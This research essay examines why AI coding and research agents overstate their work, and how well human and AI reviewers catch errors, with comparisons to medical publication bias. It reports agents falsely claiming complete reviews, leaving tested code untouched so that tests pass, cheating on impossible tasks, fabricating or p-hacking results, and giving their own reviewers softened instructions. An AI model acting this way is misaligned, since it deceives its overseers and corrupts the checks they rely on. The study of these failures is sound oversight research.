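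Smyth and colleagues also suggest a variant in which the graders make no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears only later, when the model is given a tedious or hard task. In that case, better graders would not help much, but harder training tasks might.

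### Four other explanations

Greenblatt accepts that limited ability is part of the explanation. Opus 4.5 tended to stop as it approached the end of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and it may have lost track of its instructions. But if ability were the whole explanation, stronger models should mislead less. Smyth and colleagues tested this on file reviews and found that, among models that had left files unread, the stronger members of the Claude and GPT families were about as likely to hide it as the weaker ones. An agent that had only lost track should also sometimes report finished work as unfinished. Greenblatt describes no such case, though a user has less reason to notice one.

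Models may also imitate human reports, which tend to emphasise what went well. The excuses Greenblatt collected resemble the language of such reports. Agents cited "time constraints" that did not exist, left tasks "for future work", or called a skipped part a documented limitation. Imitation could explain the wording without explaining the omissions. If it explains both, a model should already make similar false claims before reinforcement learning.

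Greenblatt suggests that training may have rewarded agents for finishing early, for example by penalising long runs or cutting them off. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6 has a context window of a million tokens and tended to stop after roughly 500,000 to 700,000, so running out of context can't be the immediate reason it stopped. A reward for stopping early also doesn't explain why agents fail to say that their work is unfinished, since they could stop early and admit it.

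Training with automatic tests could teach an agent to treat passing them as the task. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. The agent called this an "additive approach" and explained that the old versions remained "for backward compatibility". Greenblatt suspects that training had punished agents both for changing tests and for failing them, so the safest course was to leave the tested code alone. This explains the case well but not the file reviews, where the agents had no tests to pass.

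Several of these causes may operate at once, so they are hard to separate by observing finished models, but a developer could separate them by experiment. The developer would first measure false claims in a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning, to see how many come from imitation. It would then train several copies on the same long tasks. For one copy, the grader would see only the final report, and for another, it would also see a log of every action. Further copies would train without the length penalty or without the automatic tests. If Greenblatt is right, giving the grader the log should reduce false claims the most. If the main cause is limited ability, the copies should differ little.

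### When other agents believe the report

In a long project, one agent may write code, another review it, and a third continue the work, relying almost entirely on the first two agents' notes. Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer helped, particularly when he told it not to trust existing write-ups. But agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Some reviewers believed a write-up even though their instructions named the exact type of cheating that had occurred. Agents that continued a project often failed to mention earlier cheating, and Greenblatt thinks this was partly because they believed the write-ups.

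Picking the best of several attempts can make this worse, because an undetected cheat tends to look like the best attempt. Suppose ten agents try a task, two of them cheat, and a reviewer catches each cheat 70% of the time. At least one cheat will get through 51% of the time. If an undetected cheat always has the top score, the project will build on a fake result about half the time, although only a fifth of the agents cheated.

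*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a reviewer to know what to look for. The researchers gave two AI reviewers, both built with GPT-6 Astra, the reports from real programming sessions and the record of what the agent had done. The first was asked only to find unfaithful claims, meaning false or unsupported ones, and caught 60% of those the researchers had identified. The second checked for specific kinds of misreporting and raised fewer false alarms. It caught 87%, but still missed about one in eight. The researchers had both defined the kinds of misreporting and labelled the claims, so the second reviewer may have done better partly because it had learned their standards.

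Dividing the work among agents doesn't solve the problem either. Smyth and colleagues ran file reviews in which they either required or forbade the main agent to use subagents (agents it launches to do part of the work). Reviews with subagents covered more files, but when they still missed some, the final report hid this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The main agent may not see which files its subagents opened, so it could be repeating a false claim in good faith. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

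Greenblatt eventually reduced the problems in his projects with checklists, smaller tasks and fresh reviewers. He estimates that these measures resolved one aspect by about 80% and a related one by about 50%, but they slowed the work and depended on his own judgment of what was going wrong. He noticed that reviewers were worse at judging a project if it had already used periodic reviews to decide what to do next, presumably because the work had adapted to that kind of review. Trained critics may have the same problem.

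### Rates in the developers' own tests

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, which describes its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 contains the 45% cheating rate on impossible coding tasks that Bowkis and colleagues cited. *I Read All 232 Pages of the Opus 4.7 System Card*, a blog post, reproduces the results for five models:

| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
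|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as its two predecessors by default, but an instruction not to cheat reduced its rate much more than theirs. The improvement therefore helps only users who include that instruction. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each, so the smaller differences may be noise.

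A different test used impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The models ranked in a similar order, but telling them not to cheat didn't always reduce cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time under a neutral prompt and 3.8% when told not to, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Neither test measures whether the model admits what it did. A model that cheats may disclose it, and one that does nothing may still claim success. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured false claims by giving OpenAI's models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about completing it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The 29% and Anthropic's 45% measure different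 behaviour on different tasks, so comparing them can't show which company's models are more honest.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also compares the two models on more ordinary work. OpenAI took unfinished coding sessions from its own staff, had each model continue them in a simulator, and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity. For example, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. This test is closer to daily use than an impossible task, but it misses any misbehaviour the monitor can't recognise.

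The system cards for newer models describe related problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, which is overeagerness rather than overclaiming. Anthropic rated Opus 5 highly for following its constitution but found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

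Anthropic does not seem to have replied to Greenblatt's post directly. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company claims that the model "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". This claim is unlikely to satisfy Greenblatt, who had complained that earlier system cards would lead readers to expect better behaviour than he saw.

### Beyond one user's experience

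Greenblatt drew on his own experience and on impressions from people he talked to. He pushed the models close to their limits, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see fewer of these problems. He did not run controlled comparisons. For example, he saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but his projects had changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

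Smyth and colleagues measured what he had described. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a payments service before its release or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files always fit in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents covered every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs.

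In the other 774 runs, the agents admitted 152 times that their review was incomplete, didn't mention it 213 times, and explicitly claimed a complete review 409 times. Even if every agent that covered all the files also claimed a complete review, more than half of all claims of a complete review were false. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

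These agents knew from the start that they had to describe the scope of their review, whereas Greenblatt's agents usually admitted gaps when he asked afterwards. Telling agents in the original instructions to disclose gaps may therefore not replace asking them directly at the end, although nobody has compared the two on the same runs.

Greenblatt had heard that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less than Claude did. Smyth and colleagues studied newer models and found that, when the models left files uncovered, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of runs and the three Claude models in 73%. But the Claude models more often made an explicit false claim (65% against 48%), while the GPT models more often didn't mention the uncovered files.

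The rates apply only to demanding reviews; simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks especially hard on Claude. Still, the task resembles a common one in alignment research. If an agent opens 250 of 400 transcripts but reports that it reviewed them all and found no deception, the developer will treat the 150 unread ones as clean.

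Evidence from ordinary programming is also fairly worrying. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports from real sessions. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done", although the change the user wanted had not happened. The 37% also includes honest mistakes that did not make the work look better, such as an agent reporting 14 pending tasks when there were ten.

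Many users have complained of the same thing. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 cases, 10.3% of its collection, as an agent misdescribing its own actions. In one, a user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People post about failures more than successes, so these cases show that Greenblatt's experience is not unique, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

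Reported rates can be higher for research agents, and less well checked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. But it warns that such findings come almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge, and that no known study has compared these verdicts, claim by claim, with the judgments of people who had not seen the verdicts.

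### Will the problem last?

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year these behaviours would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely eliminated. The forecast is for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

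The later tests don't yet show whether this forecast is right. Smyth and colleagues found both behaviours in newer models, but they did not test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so their results can't show whether the problem has shrunk. In Anthropic's tests, cheating rates fell only when the model was told not to cheat, and Apollo's measure got worse from one OpenAI model to the next. OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, yet GPT-5.6, released later, still hid most of its incomplete reviews.

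Greenblatt expects companies to fix the overstatements that are easy to notice, since false reports about software cost their customers money. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it, as in much of the conceptual work in alignment. A partial fix could even make that work riskier, because a researcher who has learned to trust an agent's reports on code may also trust its reports on arguments that nobody can easily check.

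## AI-written papers in front of expert reviewers

Greenblatt could often expose a gap in an agent's work by asking the agent about it. A peer reviewer usually gets only the finished paper and has to find the gap alone. An AI company could use such reviewers to check safety research that its agents write. Medical journals have measured how many errors reviewers catch in papers written by people. The evidence on AI-written papers is newer and much more limited.

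### How many planted errors reviewers find

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the paper to 420 potential reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on two of the errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed how many errors they found.

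In the same year, Baxt and colleagues tested more than 200 reviewers for Annals of Emergency Medicine with a fictitious manuscript containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The major errors included unscientific methods and plainly wrong data analyses, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2013). The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and about 7% recommended accepting the paper.

The largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), involved 607 BMJ reviewers. Over several months, each reviewer received three papers describing randomised trials, all with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to groups,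 and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

These counts may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the BMJ's test reviewers recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. But a reviewer who stops listing errors because a paper is hopeless will recommend rejecting it, and many reviewers did not. Even among those who went on to review more test papers, about 30% did not recommend rejecting the first one, which the researchers considered poor enough to reject. Reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper also found fewer of its errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

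Reviewers don't seem to do better with natural errors than with planted ones, which could be unusually hard to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Training reviewers helped a little, but not for long. An earlier report on the BMJ trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), compared a day-long workshop, a home-study package and no training. On the next paper, reviewers found an average of 2.96 major errors after the workshop, 3.14 after home study and 2.13 without training. About six months later, the differences were no longer significant. Most workshop participants had expected their reviews to improve. A later systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*,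 pooled four trials of training and similar measures and found no effect on the quality of reviews, though the estimate was imprecise.

All the planted errors were in the manuscripts, so lack of access to data or code can't explain why reviewers missed them. Lack of time can't fully explain it either, because the trained reviewers found more errors without taking longer.

### An AI-written paper that passed review

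The company Sakana AI and its academic partners built a system that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how they submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The workshop focused on negative and unexpected results and received 43 submissions. Its reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated and could decline to review them, but they did not know which ones were.

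One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance and roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

That paper was about helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system added a penalty for large changes in the network's representation of its input from one step to the next, and tested this on arithmetic expressions. The penalty did not help. Reviewers praised the clear account of a negative result, and asked for a better explanation of why the idea should work and for tests on other types of network and more varied tasks.

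Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. The paper was about how well a network handles new examples, which the test measured poorly because a network can memorize the examples it was trained on. The overlap could also have hidden a real benefit from the penalty, since both versions of the network could score well on the repeated examples.

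Other flaws were in the paper itself. One caption misinterpreted its figure, and another figure showed one type of network clearly outperforming a second, contrary to the text. The description of the penalty was also unclear. Yamada and colleagues warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it applied to the representations of individual inputs. One of the two reviewers whose reviews they published made this mistake and rated their own confidence at 4 on the reviewing form. The other chose 2, which means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither review mentions the overlap or the figure that contradicted the text.

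The acceptance is also weak evidence of how often the system produces good research. People picked three ideas from about forty that the system had proposed, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each. Workshops typically accept 60–80% of papers, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. Yamada and colleagues reported all this, along with the two failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a less open developer could submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

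Some of those successes would be luck. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues looked for judges who would be harder to fool. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate computing budget. Because the original papers were not public, the agents could not look up the answers.

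The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing setups. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but both reviewers rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, dropped them after small tests, and then kept adding caveats to weak findings instead of starting again. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

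In one project, an agent had to find a way to detect when new data had made a model less accurate, without knowing the right answers. The models made predictions from tables of data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". He could confirm from his own work that the signals the agent tried do fail, so he could accept the experimental results but reject the conclusion. Another reviewer might have doubted both or believed both.

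Nguyen also recognised the detector that the agent proposed instead. The paper's sections described it inconsistently, and it was either an existing method or part of another, depending on which section was correct. He knew that the code for a competing method was public, and asked why the agent had written its own version instead of using that code. A weak version of the competing method would make the agent's method look better than it was.

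The other project is closer to alignment. The agent studied whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits through changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It trained models to be, for example, more formal or more cheerful, and tested whether harmful behaviour followed. David Africa of the AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper, knew that these harmful behaviours are hard to produce even when researchers try. He thought they didn't appear largely because the agent's training sets were small. Someone without that experience might have taken the result as evidence that the training was safe.

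An ordinary reviewer could have noticed some of the other problems. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which Africa called potentially circular. The detector proposed in the project on tables scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The agent's own AI reviewer had pointed out the unsupported leap that Nguyen criticised.

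Both experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had their own answers to the questions. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper. His complaint could reflect deeper understanding or a preference for his own approach, and he might have said the same of an agent that found a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the papers were poor by almost any standard, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, so they would have been rejected without review.

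The experiment therefore can't show how experts respond to a convincing but wrong paper. Both papers were hard to read, even after the agents had rewritten them on request. The reporting was also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Seven of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected p-hacking or selective reporting. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. The project on tables still claimed more than its real data supported, and a check for fabrication would miss that.

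### Flaws that only the logs and code reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for flaws that may not be visible in a finished paper. They tested two open-source systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, on a task they invented, in which a program learns to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Because the task was new, the systems could not have memorised answers to it.

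In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data, so an honest method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs without having looked at the test answers. In those runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. A reviewer might find a score of 100% suspicious but could not learn the cause from the paper alone.

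In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to develop or report. Researchers normally choose between versions of a method using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Choosing by test score makes the chosen version look better than it is, much as p-hacking does. The team gave each system five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on all the data, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 had never chosen that version before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

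The researchers then measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the logs and code. The reviewer was an AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told which flaw to look for. Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
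| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The overall gain in accuracy from logs and code probably exaggerates the benefit for naturally occurring flaws. Few or no projects had used test data in training or chosen a misleading measure, so the researchers added these flaws to some projects by hand. To add the test-data flaw, they changed the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have found the flaw by reading it. Accuracy also rose most for these two flaws. For the other two, logs and code raised it by 15 and 16.5 percentage points, which is still substantial.

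Even with everything available, the AI reviewer missed 22% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, about 22% of its warnings would be correct. With the paper alone, about 11% would be correct, hardly better than picking projects at random. Newer models may well do better. The study did not test human reviewers, so it can't show how much an expert would gain from the same files.

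### Time, evidence and expertise

A reviewer can miss an error because they lack time, evidence or expertise, and fixing one of these problems may do little about the others.

The workshop paper's reviewers probably missed the figure that contradicted the text because they lacked time, since a reader could find the mistake by comparing the two. BMJ reviewers in the training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. The remedy is to pay for more hours or to divide up the work, for example by having one person check every figure against the text. AI reviewers could do some of this checking, but they can't safely replace people, because several studies have found that they can be manipulated into giving favourable verdicts.

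Reviewers could not have found the overlap between training and test data, or the datasets that Agent Laboratory had replaced without reporting it, by spending more time with the same document. The ICLR reviewers of the experiment by Wen and colleagues had the same problem, because the paper did not mention the shortened stories. The reviewers needed evidence that was not in the papers. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for AI-generated papers. The logs should come from software that records every action automatically, since an agent that writes its own log can leave out the same things it leaves out of its report.

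To learn that the harmful behaviours in Africa's field are hard to produce, an editor needs a reviewer who has tried similar experiments, including ones that failed and never reached a journal. A newcomer could not have learned this from logs, and a short course is unlikely to teach it. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* reports that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology, and suggests that journals consider hiring statistical editors to check every manuscript. A developer could similarly have specialists check the parts of a safety paper that depend on their fields.

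These remedies also compete with each other. An agent that works for six days leaves far more than a reviewer can read in two hours, so providing the logs without more time may not help much. Kirgis and colleagues needed seven people besides their core team to help analyse the logs of a handful of runs. People who have worked on exactly the same question are even harder to find, and they may have written a competing answer.

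### No test yet for alignment papers

No published study seems to have measured how many errors experts catch in AI-written alignment papers. Africa's review comes closest, but it covers only one paper, which was known to be written by an AI. Because nobody had planted errors in that paper, the review can't show what he missed.

The results from medicine are a reason to expect reviewers to miss many errors in AI-written alignment papers. Medical reviewers overlooked about 70% of major errors in randomised trials, which have well-established standards. Alignment researchers have fewer shared standards, and the ones in the study by Baig and colleagues barely agreed on which proposals were better. However, a company deciding whether to release a model could give a few reviewers several days and full access to the evidence, which journals rarely do.

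A direct test would be feasible but expensive. Researchers could take AI-written alignment papers that specialists have already checked closely and plant one serious error in half of them. For example, they might shorten the text a model receives in training, or select the most favourable of five definitions of deception. One group of reviewers would get two hours with the paper, a second would get two days, and a third would get two days plus the logs and code. Each group would include specialists in the topic and researchers from neighbouring fields. Reviews of the unaltered papers would show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

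If reviewers caught 30% of the errors under one condition and 50% under another, the researchers would need about 90 reviews of flawed papers per condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At two days per review, each condition would take about 180 days of expert time, plus the time to review sound papers. Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that remain after training for approval, so the test should include mistakes from real agents' work that researchers discovered only later.

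## Antidepressant trials and the reporting of welcome results

Peer reviewers can judge only the papers that reach them. If a researcher runs five studies and submits only the one that worked, a careful reviewer may approve it without knowing about the other four. Readers of a whole field have the same problem, and they usually can't tell how serious it is because there is no list of the missing studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have such a list for antidepressants.

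A drug company must register with the FDA every trial it plans to use in an application to sell a drug. It must state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the trial succeeds. Later it must report the results using those methods and give the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians analyse it again. These requirements don't govern what appears in medical journals.

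### Two records of the same trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They examined 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They called a trial questionable if the FDA considered it neither positive nor clearly negative, for example because the drug helped only on several secondary measures.

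| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who had read all 48 favourable articles would have had little way of knowing that 11 of them (23%) described trials the FDA had not judged positive.

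The articles also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the published figure was about a third too high, and the excess for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Every drug still beat the placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials, so doctors who relied on the journals overestimated drugs that did work.

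The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because the researchers left out articles that covered several trials. They also couldn't tell whether companies had withheld disappointing trials or editors had rejected them. Editors sometimes reject sound work because of its results. In *A vaccine against bias*, an account of trying to reform journals, the psychologist Chambers recalls that his first paper was rejected in 1999, although one reviewer called its methods solid. Another had found its results "only moderately interesting".

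### Missing trials and favourable write-ups

Publication bias occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published, while spin affects how a published study describes its result. The antidepressant figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. If every published article had agreed with the FDA's verdict on its trial, 37 of the 51 articles (73%) would have been positive. By this estimate, publication bias raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and spin raised it to 94%.

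The result is similar for effect sizes. The published trials had an average effect of 0.37 by the FDA's figures, compared with 0.31 for all trials. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the inflation, and differences between the articles and the FDA's figures account for the other 0.04. Someone who recovered every missing trial but trusted the published articles would remove only part of the distortion.

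In all 11 misleading articles, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the article presented a different, favourable result as if it were the main one. Two articles reported the primary outcome less prominently, and nine left it out. A reviewer could have caught the problem in those nine only by asking for the original plan. An AI agent that p-hacks can hide its choice of result in the same way.

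Spin is also common in articles that disclose a disappointing main result. Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 72 such trials from across medicine. They counted as spin any reporting that stressed a treatment's benefits or drew attention away from the non-significant result, whatever the writers' motive. They found it in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full articles, and in 18% of the titles. A careful reader could have noticed much of it by comparing the conclusion with the results.

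Experts don't reliably make that correction. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes an experiment with 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed grants. Researchers took abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant main results and spun conclusions, rewrote each one without the spin, and randomly gave each clinician one version or the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read a spun abstract rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, than those who read a rewritten one. Some of them may have sensed a problem and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment. Both effects were small and only just significant.

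Patients and caregivers seem easier to sway than the clinicians. Boutron's group tested news stories on them in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*. For stories about large randomised trials, readers rated the treatment's benefit at 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The clinicians had read different texts, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

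### Exaggeration in press releases

News stories often begin with a university's press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, such as saying that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that wine drinkers have it more often. Among press releases on correlational studies, 33% overstated the causal claim. Among those on studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% overstated what the results meant for people.

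When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did so too, compared with 18% when it did not. These figures come from an observational study, so they can't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, but that is the most likely explanation. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve these releases, so they can't put all the blame on press officers.

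Exaggeration brought press releases little measurable gain in news coverage. Of those that overstated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference consistent with chance. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with later press releases and found almost no difference in coverage for causal claims (57% against 56%). They confirmed that news stories tended to share the press releases' exaggerations of causes and of animal results, but not of health advice, which had proved hard to define. They also cited a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so exaggeration may increase coverage in some places.

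### What made reporting more honest

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of the 30 trials of these drugs positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their disappointing results, six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that made them look positive. For the older drugs, the 2022 paper says 11% of the trials not judged positive were reported honestly, though the counts in the original paper give 8%.

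The combined article shows how the two mechanisms can work together. It pooled two unsuccessful trials and used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who had dropped out. The pooled result was significant, but it would not have been under the planned method. The abstract did not mention the trials' separate, non-significant results, which began on the fifth page of the results section.

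The published effect size for the newer drugs was 0.29, and the FDA's was 0.24. This excess of 0.05 was half the 0.10 found for the older drugs, but it was still about a fifth of the FDA's figure because the newer drugs looked weaker. The excess disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. With four drugs and 30 trials, the evidence that reporting improved is fairly convincing, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

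Trial registration probably helped. Researchers enter a trial and its planned outcomes in a public database before they know the results, so others can later see whether the trial went unpublished or its outcomes changed. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials from before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 trials from 2000 on, all were registered in advance, and 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

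Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them are published, so missing studies are unlikely to explain the change. They warn that other things changed around the same time. For instance, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The best evidence that registration caused the change is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success.

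A trial registry helps only if researchers use it. Leading journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. A US law of 2007 also required registration for many trials, but according to Turner and colleagues' update, the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

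Registered reports go further by basing approval on a study's question and methods. Researchers submit these before running the study, and if reviewers approve them, the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds, as the Center for Open Science explains in *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*. Reviewers later check only that the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. Chambers, whose first paper was rejected because its results were dull, helped develop the format.

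*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Researchers may choose the registered report format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. But 96% is hard to believe as an honest success rate, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support only 80% of them.

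### How far the comparison with AI holds

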